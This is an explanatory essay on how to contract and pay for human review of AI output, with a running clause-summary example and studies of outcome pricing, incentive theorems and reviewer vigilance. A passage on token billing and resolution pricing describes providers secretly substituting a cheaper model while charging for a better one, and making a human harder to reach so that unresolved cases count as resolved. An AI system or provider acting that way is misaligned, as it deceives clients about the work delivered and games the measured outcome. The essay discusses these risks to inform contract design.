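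### What happened when governments paid for results

In principle, a provider paid by outcomes should lose money if it neglects the work. Governments have tried this kind of pay on a large scale in job training. Under a 1982 US law, more than 620 local training centers ran a federal program for disadvantaged workers, and those that met performance targets received modest budget increases. In *Making Government Accountable*, Courty and Marschke (2003) describe what followed.

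The program was meant to raise what trainees could earn over their working lives. The Department of Labor couldn't wait that long, so it measured things like the share of trainees who had a job on the day they left. Centers could choose when a trainee officially left. *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects* (Koning and Heinrich, 2013) summarizes earlier work by Courty and Marschke, which showed that centers used this freedom to collect more awards. Centers delayed the exits of trainees who were doing poorly in bad years, and let more of them leave in good years once they were confident of reaching the target.

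Courty and Marschke tested whether the timing game took resources away from training, and report in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* that it harmed the program's true goal. The Department of Labor changed the measures as it learned about such behavior, but local managers knew the daily operation much better and could then look for ways around the new ones. A law firm that earns a bonus for reporting fewer than five errors a quarter could similarly delay reporting the fifth until the next quarter.

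Koning and Heinrich studied a stronger version in the Netherlands, where private companies helped unemployed and disabled people find work. Between 2002 and 2005 the government moved some groups of clients from contracts that paid partly for job placements to contracts that paid only for placements. Koning and Heinrich estimated the effect by comparing changes in the groups that switched with changes in the groups that didn't. More of the readily employable clients found jobs, but the jobs didn't last any longer. People with poorer prospects found no more jobs than before.

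They also found signs that companies turned away difficult clients and "parked" others, accepting them but doing little for them. This happened mainly in small groups, where a few failures could cost the company a large share of its income, and it had little effect on the overall results. The Dutch evidence therefore suggests that paying only for results did fairly mild harm, and it improved the outcome that the government measured for the people who were easiest to help.

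Parking, or neglecting the hard cases, would do more harm in a contract review. A firm paid for each accepted summary will want to spend its time on short, clear clauses and hurry through the tangled ones, where the AI probably makes most of its mistakes.

### How sellers of AI agents charge for results

AI agents should be easier to pay by result than job counselors, since a computer can log everything they do. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, charges customers of its AI agent platform, Agentforce, a license fee per user plus a fee per conversation or per action. In 2026 it added a price per resolution for an agent that answers support questions, according to Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos. The customer pays only if the agent resolves the issue from start to finish, and pays nothing if the person seeking support asks for a human.

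Under that rule, a customer who gives up or leaves satisfied with a wrong answer can count as resolved, because they didn't ask for a human. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 support questions at an invented price of $1 per resolution. It answers 600 correctly, 250 people ask for a human, 100 leave with a wrong answer, and 50 give up. If everybody who didn't ask for a human counts as resolved, the client pays $750, of which $150 is for failures. The seller would also earn more by making a human harder to reach.

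Whoever keeps the log therefore has a good deal of power over the bill. The agent runs on the seller's platform, so the seller presumably makes the first count of what the agent resolved. A client can check that count against its own records, for example by looking for people who came back with the same question within a week. Without a check like this, the seller both does the work and decides whether it succeeded.

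Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to companies and governments, shows how limited outcome pricing still is. According to Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos, it moved from building custom systems for each client, project by project, to subscriptions plus charges for computing, with payments for outcomes only in some contracts. Most of the data its software collects measures how much clients use it, not how much they benefit from it.

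Consulting firms report a larger share, but McKinsey's figure of about a quarter of its fees leaves out how much of each fee was at risk and who judged whether the client got its outcome.

### Whose work caused the result

Even an honest and complete log doesn't show whose work caused the result. The US training program counted every trainee who left with a job, including those who would have found one anyway. The Department of Labor tried to correct for this by giving each center its own target, based on the local economy and the kind of people it enrolled. Properly measuring the program's effect required an experiment in which some accepted applicants were kept out for 18 months so that researchers could compare them with those allowed in. The experiment covered only 16 centers, took seven years and by one estimate cost over $21 million.

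Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos say AI services need the same kind of comparison, such as a trial that withholds the service from a random group of cases. This works well for an AI support agent that handles thousands of questions a day, because the client can send a random tenth of them to human staff and compare the results.

Payment by results doesn't suit the contract review. Suppose the buyer leaves a random 500 summaries unchecked, has the other 500 checked carefully, and compares the trouble each half causes in the first year. At an error rate of 1%, the unchecked half contains about five wrong summaries. If each has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, there is a 59% chance that none is, and the two halves would look identical. At an error rate of 5%, the experiment would be more informative, but the unchecked half would cost the buyer an expected $12,500.

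Losses from the deal are an even worse guide, because the buyer often can't tell whether a bad summary caused them. For work like this, Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos expect contracts that mix a base fee with a payment for results to be permanent rather than a step toward pure outcome pricing.

### Billing by the token

Many AI services charge for use rather than results, usually by the token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Token billing is much like an hourly fee in that the client pays for what goes into the work, pays more for a long answer than a short one, and has trouble seeing what it is buying. The client also can't easily tell which model produced an answer, so a provider could charge for its best model and send some of the work to a cheaper one, much as a law firm might bill a trainee's work at a partner's rate.

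*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) asks how a client who can leave at any time should pay a provider that could do this. In its data on a set of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50%, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much to run. If Sonnet costs $1 a task and Opus costs $3.36, three obvious contracts fail.

- With a flat rate per task, the provider saves $2.36 on every task by using the cheaper model.
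- With a payment per success, a client who only needs one success leaves after getting it. The provider then receives one payment whichever model it used. Reaching that success costs about $5.50 on average with the better model and $2 with the cheaper one.
- With a large payment only if every task succeeds, a client who leaves after the first failure never pays, so the provider has no reason to spend more.

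The proposed solution is to run a statistical test on the provider's whole record whenever the client leaves. The test compares how likely that record of successes and failures would be with the promised model and with the cheaper one. The provider receives a fixed sum if the record is at least as likely with the promised model, and nothing otherwise. With these two models, the provider must succeed on about 56% of tasks to be paid, which for ten tasks means at least six successes.

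Under this formula, the test can be expensive. If a client is sure to leave after ten tasks, and the better model passes 66% of the time and the cheaper one 38%, the sum paid for passing must be about $84 to remove the provider's gain from cheating. An honest provider then receives about $55 on average for work that costs $33.60, and goes unpaid about one time in three. Velasevic and colleagues show that the client can relax the test to protect honest providers, but the sum at stake then has to rise. If the test must also work for clients who leave at other times, the sum required stays the same or rises.

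One version is for clients who don't know how the models perform. The provider promises an average quality level, and an auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when an output falls short of the promise and drops when an output exceeds it. If the client withholds payment only when the score passes 20, a provider that keeps its promise has at most a 5% chance of losing the payment, no matter when the client decides to leave.

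This improves on paying by the token, because the provider's money depends on a record that builds up over time. But the client needs enough bargaining power to set the terms, and most people who buy AI by the token accept a published price. The contract also needs a way to judge each output or batch as it arrives. Coding tasks come with automated tests that do this almost for free. Each verdict on a clause summary would cost $2, because somebody has to read the clause. The contract sets out how the buyer uses the results of checking, but the buyer still has to pay for the checking.

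### Which errors a results payment catches

A results payment works for errors that are found before the final payment and that the buyer can trace to the provider. The clause summaries could contain several kinds of errors.

| Error | When the buyer would notice | Would a results payment catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A summary is missing or unreadable | On delivery | Yes |
| The rent or a payment date is wrong | At the next invoice | Usually |
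| The summary misses a tenant's right to end the lease | When the tenant uses it, perhaps years later | Rarely |
| The summary reports a restriction that isn't in the contract | Probably never, since the buyer just avoids doing something it was free to do | No |

Better measurement can move an error up this table only if the error leaves something to measure. If a buyer doesn't attempt a deal because of a restriction that never existed, no monitoring system will record the missed deal.

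Paying for results can also lead the provider to check the wrong summaries. Suppose 600 of the summaries concern payment dates, where the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and 400 concern termination rights, where it is wrong 11% of the time. Together they contain 50 errors, the same 5% as before. The buyer deducts $300 from the provider's fee for each error it finds within a year. It will find 90% of the wrong dates in that time, but only 2% of the wrong termination rights.

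Checking a payment date then saves the provider an average of $2.70 in deductions, which is more than the $2 it costs. Checking a termination right saves only 66 cents. A provider that responds to these incentives checks all 600 dates, which prevents $3,000 in losses, and approves the 400 termination rights unread. Skipping those checks saves the provider $800 and leaves the buyer with 44 errors, which cost $22,000. The deduction would have to exceed $900 per error before the provider found it worthwhile to check the termination rights, where most of the mistakes are.

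## Why does paying reviewers for accuracy stop working as AI improves?

Suppose the buyer could see whether a summary was correct as soon as a reviewer approved it. Late discovery and untraceable losses would no longer matter. The obvious contract would then be accuracy-based pay, with an amount R for each correct summary and nothing for a wrong one. The buyer wouldn't need to know how the reviewer had worked.

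A reviewer who checks a summary ends up with a correct one every time, and earns R minus the $2 cost of the check. A reviewer who approves it unread still earns R whenever the AI got it right, which happens with probability 1 − p. So checking pays when

R − 2 ≥ (1 − p) × R, which simplifies to R ≥ 2 ÷ p

A check changes the reviewer's pay only when the AI was wrong. If one summary in 20 is wrong, the reviewer has to do 20 checks on average, costing $40, to earn one extra payment, so that payment has to be at least $40. If one in 100 is wrong, the payment has to be at least $200. The table gives the totals for the whole job.

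| Error rate p | Pay needed per correct summary | Total pay for 1,000 | Expected loss if nobody checks | Buyer's gain from the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 10% | $20 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| 6.3% | about $32 | about $32,000 | about $32,000 | $0 |
| 5% | $40 | $40,000 | $25,000 | −$15,000 |
| 1% | $200 | $200,000 | $5,000 | −$195,000 |

The checks still cost only $2,000 in every row. At an error rate of 5%, the other $38,000 is economic rent, or pay beyond what it takes to get someone to accept the job. The buyer can't recover it because limited liability stops the pay for a wrong summary from going below zero. The buyer can only raise the reward for correct summaries, 95% of which were correct before the review.

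The contract is worth signing when the loss it prevents, $500 × p, is more than the pay it requires, $2 ÷ p. This is true when p² exceeds 2 ÷ 500, or when p exceeds about 6.3%. Checking is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.4%, so when p is between 0.4% and 6.3%, the buyer should want every summary checked but can't buy the checks profitably with this contract.

An existing contract can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose R is $41, enough to make checking worthwhile at an error rate of 5%, and then an update to the AI cuts the error rate to 1%. A reviewer who checks earns $39 per summary, while one who approves everything unread earns an average of $40.59, so a sensible reviewer stops checking. The improvement in the AI therefore raises the number of wrong finished summaries from zero to ten in 1,000.

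### Why a buyer might prefer a worse AI

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. Wharton's AI initiative summarized their research in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which it wrote with the help of generative AI and then edited. According to the summary, a rational manager might limit or delay the use of AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people more engaged.

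All three make sense for the clause summaries when the AI is wrong 5% of the time. An accuracy contract costs the buyer $40 a summary. Leaving the drafts unchecked costs an average of $25 in errors. Going back to a paralegal who writes each summary by hand costs $10, if the buyer can be sure the paralegal isn't using AI.

If an AI gets one summary in five wrong, paying the reviewer $10 per correct summary is enough to make them check every one, so no errors get through and the buyer pays $10 per summary. Leaving a better AI's work unchecked is cheaper than that only if its error rate is below 2%. So a buyer who can only pay for accuracy should turn down a free upgrade from an AI that is wrong 20% of the time to one that is wrong 5% of the time.

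That comparison favors the worse AI because it assumes that correcting a wrong summary takes no extra time. If each correction takes ten minutes, or $10 of the reviewer's time, the reviewer needs $20 per correct summary at a 20% error rate, and the better AI is preferable once it is wrong less than 4% of the time. The odd preference for the worse AI remains, but over a narrower range of error rates.

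Some evidence suggests that worse tools make people try harder. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters with a lower-quality AI spent more time on résumés and were less likely to accept its pick automatically. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites theoretical work by Guan and colleagues in which the most accurate machine may not give the best result from human and machine together. But buying a worse AI is an expensive way to keep a reviewer attentive, since the reviewer has to find and fix the extra errors. If the buyer can plant a few known errors among the summaries, that has a similar effect and costs less.

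Cheaper checks also help. Cachon argues in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection faster or easier for people will improve results. But the improvement is slow under accuracy pay, because the 6.3% threshold is the square root of the ratio of the cost of a check to the cost of an error. If better software cuts the cost of a check from $2 to 50 cents, the threshold falls only by half, to 3.2%, even though checking would then be worth doing at any error rate above 0.1%.

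### Whether a cleverer formula helps

The simplest way to pay for accuracy is a fixed reward for each correct item. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove two theorems about whether a more elaborate formula can do better. In their model, a reviewer chooses how much effort to make, and more effort raises the chance of catching an AI error, with diminishing returns. The pay for each item can depend on which items in the whole set are correct, and on chance.

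The same problem affects most of the schemes a buyer would think of, such as checking a random sample and paying only for the correct items in it, paying a bonus for overall accuracy, or paying reviewers for agreeing with each other. If the buyer checks one summary in ten, for example, and pays only for the correct ones, the pay per correct summary has to be ten times as high, $400 at an error rate of 5%, so the average pay is still $40.

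The first theorem covers pay that rises in proportion to the number of correct items, for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk. To sustain any given level of effort, average pay must be at least C ÷ p, where C depends on that level. The $2 ÷ p in the contract review follows this pattern, and Yin and colleagues treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of it.

The second theorem covers any formula in which a correct item never reduces pay. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, the average pay must be at least C × log(1 ÷ p), with a different constant. The argument goes roughly like this:

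1. Extra effort raises the accuracy of the finished work only by p times the increase in the chance of catching an error. To make the effort worthwhile, pay has to rise steeply with accuracy, and the smaller p is, the steeper it has to be.
2. In terms of the finished work, this means that at accuracy x, pay has to be rising at a rate of at least C ÷ (1 − x).
3. Pay can't start below zero. Adding up all those increases from zero accuracy to x gives at least C × log(1 ÷ (1 − x)), which has no upper limit as x approaches 1.

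The two theorems differ a lot in strength. When the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, 1 ÷ p rises fifty-fold, while log(1 ÷ p) rises about 2.3-fold. So the general theorem proves that pay must keep rising as AI approaches perfection, but not that it becomes unaffordable at error rates anyone is likely to meet.

Both theorems assume that pay is never negative, that the items are alike, that the reviewer makes the same effort on each, and that the reviewer knows p. The proof of the second theorem also requires one fixed pay formula to sustain the effort at every possible error rate. This condition matters more in practice, because a real buyer can change the formula when the AI changes.

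### One bonus for the whole job

A buyer who knows p, and can see whether the finished work is correct, can do far better than $40 a summary. Suppose the buyer pays a single bonus if all 1,000 summaries are correct and nothing otherwise. A reviewer who reads none of them wins the bonus with probability (1 − p)^1000, so checking everything pays if the bonus is at least

$2,000 ÷ (1 − (1 − p)^1000)

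| Error rate p | Total pay needed, per correct summary | Total pay needed, one bonus for the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| 1% | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.4% | $500,000 | $2,037 |
| 0.1% | $2,000,000 | $3,163 |

The single bonus is cheap because it gives the reviewer no credit for the 950 summaries that the AI got right. It also discourages skipping just a few. At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer who leaves 20 summaries unread saves $40 but has a 64% chance of losing the whole bonus. For a job of fixed size, the cost of the bonus eventually rises sharply as the error rate falls, reaching about $21,000 at 0.01%, but by then the summaries aren't worth checking.

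This seriously qualifies the paradox, and the 6.3% threshold applies to contracts that pay item by item. Velasevic and colleagues rejected a similar all-or-nothing payment for AI services because the client could walk away after the first failure. That objection doesn't apply here because the buyer needs the whole set.

To find out whether all 1,000 summaries are correct, the buyer would normally have to pay somebody trustworthy another $2,000 to review them all again. Checking a sample costs less but is less reliable. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 100 unread summaries contains no errors 37% of the time.

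Real reviewers also miss errors. If a careful reviewer catches four errors in five and the AI is wrong 5% of the time, about ten errors remain, and the reviewer wins the bonus roughly once in 23,000 jobs. The buyer could allow up to 20 remaining errors, which a careful reviewer would almost always achieve. But a reviewer who skipped 100 summaries would still pass about 95% of the time and save $200. The bonus would have to be at least about $4,000 to make skipping unprofitable, though that is still only a tenth of what the per-summary contract costs.

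Contracts like this are rare in professional work, probably because reasonable lawyers can disagree about whether a summary fairly represents its clause, and a single disputed summary could decide whether the reviewer earns $4,000 or nothing.

The theorems also leave out some other contracts, such as fines. At an error rate of 5%, a fee of $2 per summary is enough to pay for the check if the reviewer can afford a $40 fine for each wrong summary. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proves a general version of this for risk-neutral employees. If the chance of an audit is fixed and the employer can collect the fine, the employee does the amount of checking that is best for everyone when the expected fine equals the damage from an error. If the audit covers one summary in ten, the fine for a $500 error has to be $5,000, which again fails for a freelancer who doesn't have the money.

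The theorems also don't cover pay for direct evidence of checking, such as a record of what the reviewer opened and corrected, or pay for catching planted errors, which is Yin and colleagues' solution. When the buyer decides how many errors to plant, the reviewer's chance of earning a reward by checking no longer depends on p.

### When AI makes careless work cheaper

So far p has done all the damage. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, find a second way that AI can raise the price of careful work, even if the error rate doesn't change. In their model, a worker who makes a high effort always produces good output, and one who makes a low effort produces it with probability q. Pay can't go below zero. For good output, the firm must pay at least

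(cost of high effort − cost of low effort) ÷ (1 − q)

to get high effort. In the contract review, the gap in cost is $2 and 1 − q is the AI's error rate, so this is the same $2 ÷ p. But the gap can also change. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes passable work easier by more than it makes careful work easier. They base this on studies of writing and customer support in which AI mostly sped up the early stages of a task and helped weaker workers most, which is fairly indirect evidence about the gap itself.

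Suppose a paralegal working by hand could write a careful summary in $10 worth of time or a careless one in $9 worth. Suppose also that 5% of the careless summaries were wrong, and that the buyer paid only for correct ones.

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the worker of a careful summary | $10 | $2 |
| Cost to the worker of a careless summary | $9 | $0 |
| Share of careless summaries that are wrong | 5% | 5% |
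| Pay needed to get careful work | $20 | $40 |
| Buyer's cost of accepting careless work (pay plus expected errors) | $34 | $25 |

Before AI, the buyer's best choice is to pay $20 for careful work, and the paralegal makes a $10 profit. With AI, the buyer's best choice is to accept careless work at a cost of $25, and the paralegal makes no profit. Both sides are worse off even though a careful summary takes 80% less time to produce.

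Fahn and colleagues call the first arrangement a good job and the second a bad job, and they prove that AI can push firms from the first to the second, leaving both firm and worker worse off. If the pay stays at $20, a paralegal who quietly approves AI drafts makes an average of $19 a summary instead of $10, so the paralegal will still use AI, whatever the buyer wants. Fahn and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Challapally and colleagues in which about 40% of firms had bought official subscriptions to AI tools, but employees at over 90% used personal ones for work.

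Workers with few alternatives bear most of the loss. If the paralegal could earn a good living elsewhere, the buyer would have to pay well just to fill the job, and that pay might also be enough to motivate careful work. Fahn and colleagues therefore argue that better unemployment benefits could preserve some good jobs, though they have not tested the claim.

### Reviewers who are bad at checking

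Reviewers also differ in skill. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. The worker gains from a success, loses from a failure, and gives up the time spent. Workers vary in how quickly they do the task themselves and in how many errors they find for a given amount of checking.

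In the basic model, a worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of the work they hand to the AI, so they hand over all of it or none. Two nearly identical workers can therefore behave very differently. In the paper's illustrative example, among people who are poor at checking, one who is just fast enough does everything by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. One who is slightly slower gives everything to the AI, checks nothing, and succeeds 65% of the time.

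A better AI can make this worse. If the AI in that example improves from 65% to 70% accuracy, some people who were 75% accurate working by hand switch to unchecked AI work that is 70% accurate.

The change from checking to not checking is more gradual. With the paper's numbers, a moderately fast worker whose checking ability is 0.5 on the model's scale catches about 40% of the AI's errors. An equally fast worker at 0.2 catches 5.5%, and below about 0.18 checking isn't worthwhile for the worker. A buyer who pays every reviewer the same amount for accuracy might therefore get real checks from one and almost none from another, and see little difference in their finished summaries.

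Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data from a study of radiologists, using one clinician and 38 cases. The clinician alone was right on 17 cases, the AI on 14, and the clinician with the AI on 15, while the average time per case fell from 173 seconds to 117. The model predicts this pattern for someone with weak checking skills, but a difference of two cases is far too small to confirm it, and Huang and colleagues say the exercise isn't an empirical validation.

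In this model, more workers check the AI's output if the employer can observe checking and pays for it. Workers in the model can also misjudge the AI, and those who overrate it delegate more and check less. In the contract review, a reviewer who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 5% won't check for less than $200 per correct summary.

### Pride, reputation and the next job

All these models assume that the reviewer skips a check whenever skipping leaves them better off financially. Many lawyers would be ashamed to do that. Suppose that approving a summary unread bothers the reviewer as much as losing $1 would. The pay needed for checking then falls to $1 ÷ p, which is $20 instead of $40 at an error rate of 5%, and $100 instead of $200 at 1%. If it bothers them as much as losing $2, they check without any incentive, and the buyer only has to cover their time. Even a little professional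 pride therefore saves the buyer a lot of money, and it saves more as the AI improves.

The effect of pride depends on what the reviewer is proud of, though. Some people feel bad only when an error gets through. If missing an error bothers a reviewer as much as losing $10, the pay needed falls from $40 to $30 at a 5% error rate, but only from $200 to $190 at a 1% error rate. Such a reviewer becomes less careful as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to miss.

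According to Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon, professional norms alone aren't enough to keep people attentive when AI rarely fails. Fahn and colleagues count effort from intrinsic motivation as part of low effort, so their formula gives the price of any additional care. A buyer can't learn from either source how much pride a given reviewer has, and $2 per summary isn't much to overcome for someone whose license is at stake.

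Reputation works like a fine paid from the reviewer's future income. If an error has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, the reviewer will check at an error rate of 5% as long as each discovered error would cost them at least $400 in lost business. At an error rate of 1%, it has to cost them $2,000. A law firm could easily lose that much profit from one embarrassing lease, but a little-known freelancer may have less to lose. The required loss still rises in proportion to 1 ÷ p, where p is the error rate, so reputation becomes a weaker incentive as AI improves, but it costs the buyer nothing. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models who should be liable for AI errors and finds that reputational concerns, people's ability to supervise the AI and the AI's accuracy have no simple relationship to overall welfare.

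A buyer with regular work can also motivate a reviewer with the prospect of future jobs. Suppose the buyer pays $2,500 for checking 1,000 summaries, which gives a careful reviewer $500 of profit, and never hires the reviewer again if an error comes to light. At an error rate of 1%, the summaries contain about ten errors, and if the reviewer approves them unread, the chance that at least one surfaces is about 65%. Skipping the checks saves the reviewer $2,000 but risks all later jobs. For checking to be worthwhile, the future work has to be worth about $3,100 to the reviewer, which takes seven more jobs at $500 each. At an error rate of 0.4%, it takes twelve jobs.

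That is much cheaper than $200 per correct summary, which may be why ordinary professional relationships work better than the per-item contract would suggest. It works for a private equity firm that buys several companies a year, but not for a family business making its only acquisition, because the family can't promise seven more.

### Errors that come in recognizable places

The derivation assumed that every summary was equally likely to be wrong. Suppose instead that, as in the earlier example, the AI gets 1% of the 600 payment dates wrong and 11% of the 400 termination rights. The overall error rate is still 5%, so a contract that treats all the summaries alike would cost $40,000, more than the $25,000 expected loss if nobody checks anything. But the buyer can leave the dates unchecked, at an expected loss of $3,000, and offer $18.18 ($2 ÷ 11%) for each correct summary of a termination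 right, which costs $7,273. The total is about $10,300. If all 50 errors were among 100 summaries that the buyer could identify in advance, $4 for each correct one would be enough.

This is why Bastani and Cachon favor an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over one that is equally reliable at every task. Cachon also thinks knowing when to let the AI take a task is a valuable skill, separate from reviewing or fixing its work.

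One way to find where the AI is weak is to look at its confidence in each case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. The best policy in the study was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Most of the benefit came from sorting the cases, and showing people the prediction added almost nothing.

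Sorting by confidence helps with clause summaries only if the AI is less confident about the ones it gets wrong. A summary that leaves out a tenant's right to end the lease can read just as smoothly as a complete one. Developers and reviewers are also likely to deal with the most recognizable errors first, so the errors that remain in a better AI may be more scattered. If 1% of summaries are wrong and nobody can tell which, a buyer who pays per correct summary must again pay $200 for each one to make a $2 check worth the reviewer's effort.

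## Do people rubber-stamp AI work, and does money change that?

The pay formulas so far mostly assume that a reviewer either checks a summary and finds any error, or skips the check because skipping pays better. Real reviewers also miss errors because they lack the time or skill to catch them, or because they look carefully and still don't see them. A bonus should help most with reviewers who could find the errors but don't bother to look.

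### Errors that are too rare to notice

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Experts also miss more targets when the targets are rare. Over nine months, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into an urban hospital's regular screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of the study. When six radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. In a game about screening luggage, players spotted 92% of the banned items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that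 turned up less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes a common explanation for why people miss rare targets. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find. Some misses are hasty answers, which people catch if they can correct their last response, so review software should probably have an undo button.

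These rates may not apply to contracts, since reading a clause is slower than scanning an image. If they did, a careful reviewer would catch only 70% of the wrong summaries when 1% of summaries are wrong. A check would then save the buyer $3.50 on average instead of $5, and the pay needed to make it worthwhile would rise from $200 per correct summary to about $286. A bonus might persuade a reviewer to search for longer, but the mammographers presumably already had strong reasons to look for cancer.

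### When checking makes the work worse

Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters is probably the best-known evidence that good AI makes people careless. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at math to interview. One group had an AI that was right 85% of the time, one had an AI that was right 75% of the time, one had perfect predictions, and one had no AI. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They earned about $40 an hour on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

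The extra time recruiters spent with the worse AI may not have improved their decisions. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) reports that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. He adds that the instructions gave the better AI a higher percentage but also described it more warmly, so the wording might have caused the effect. Since every group could earn the same bonus, the experiment can't show what the bonus did.

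Collins also points out that recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% if they had accepted every recommendation unread, about ten points more than they scored by overriding some of them.

The same could happen in the clause review. Suppose a reviewer catches every wrong summary but also wrongly changes one correct summary in 100, and each of those mistakes costs the buyer $500. At an error rate of 5%, the check prevents $25 in losses per summary and causes $4.75, a net saving of $20.25 for a $2 check. At an error rate of 1%, it prevents $5 and causes $4.95, so the buyer pays $2 to save $0.05.

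Radiologists sometimes rely on AI too much and sometimes too little. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 45% correctly. But in an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal, Tobias Salz and colleagues, radiologists gave a real AI's predictions too little weight, and seeing the predictions didn't reliably improve their diagnoses.

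### What a bonus for accuracy does

The most encouraging result for bonuses comes from Shaw and Nave (2026), *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. People solved reasoning puzzles and could consult a language model, which was rigged to give wrong answers to some of them. When people in the control group consulted it and got a wrong answer, they rejected the answer only 20% of the time. A second group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong answers 42% of the time. Across all the puzzles with AI available, they got 63% right, compared with 50% in the control group. They also followed the model's correct answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become more suspicious of it.

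Shaw and Nave tested the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Feedback may account for much of the effect, since reviewers who get it soon notice when a model is often wrong. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who got the same feedback would have to go through 69 summaries to have an even chance of seeing at least one AI mistake. Somebody would also have to check each summary again to provide the feedback.

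Money had less effect in experiments on saying "I don't know", which a reviewer ought to say when a contract is too unclear to tell whether its summary is right. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and chose the questions and the AI model so that the AI's answers would almost always be wrong.

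In the fourth of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 32% of the time, while people who could ask the AI declined 2% of the time. Some participants stood to gain 10 cents for a right answer and lose 10 cents for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. Among them, people with AI declined 8% of the time and asked it for advice on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. They answered 16% correctly, up from 11%, but people without AI and with the same stakes answered 27% correctly. Declining cost nothing, but the people with AI answered almost everything and lost about six cents a question on average. In an earlier version that mentioned the money only once, at the start, the money had no significant effect on how often people declined.

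*Raising the Stakes* (2024) also found that money helped. People judging whether online reviews were fake were better at ignoring an AI's bad advice when they stood to lose more.

The clearest null result comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which Google DeepMind researchers paid people by the hour to judge whether sentences written by Google's AI model Gemini were accurate. They focused on the 280 sentences an AI fact-checker was least sure about. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. Without AI help, accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it. For raters who saw search results and quotations the AI had gathered, accuracy was 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters less accurate on sentences the AI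 had misjudged, and the bonus did not reduce that harm.

The bonus slowed the raters down, so they apparently tried harder, but they didn't do much better. It may have helped a little with difficult cases. With the bonus, raters without AI help correctly judged 67% of the sentences that the AI had misjudged, up from 61%, a barely significant difference. Jain and colleagues ran the bonus experiments with AI help a week after the others, which slightly weakens the comparison between them.

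These results fit together fairly well when we consider how much extra effort could have helped in each study. Shaw and Nave's puzzles can be solved with a few minutes' thought, so people who cared more could do better. Jain's raters were judging hard sentences, and 80% was far above what most of them could manage. They were also paid hourly and told to put quality ahead of quantity, so they had little reason to skip checks. A bonus would probably do more for a reviewer on a fixed fee, who earns $2 for every check skipped.

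### Paying people to disagree with the AI

A buyer might also pay reviewers to work independently of the AI. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues start from the same idea as the $2 ÷ p formula, that people accept AI advice when checking isn't worth the effort. They asked 180 people to identify blurry images within five minutes. For each image, participants could accept an AI's answer or identify it themselves.

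| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | Correct overall | Correct where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6p per correct answer | 51% | 17% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving any image correctly | 13% | 45% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving correctly where the AI is unsure | 20% | 32% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

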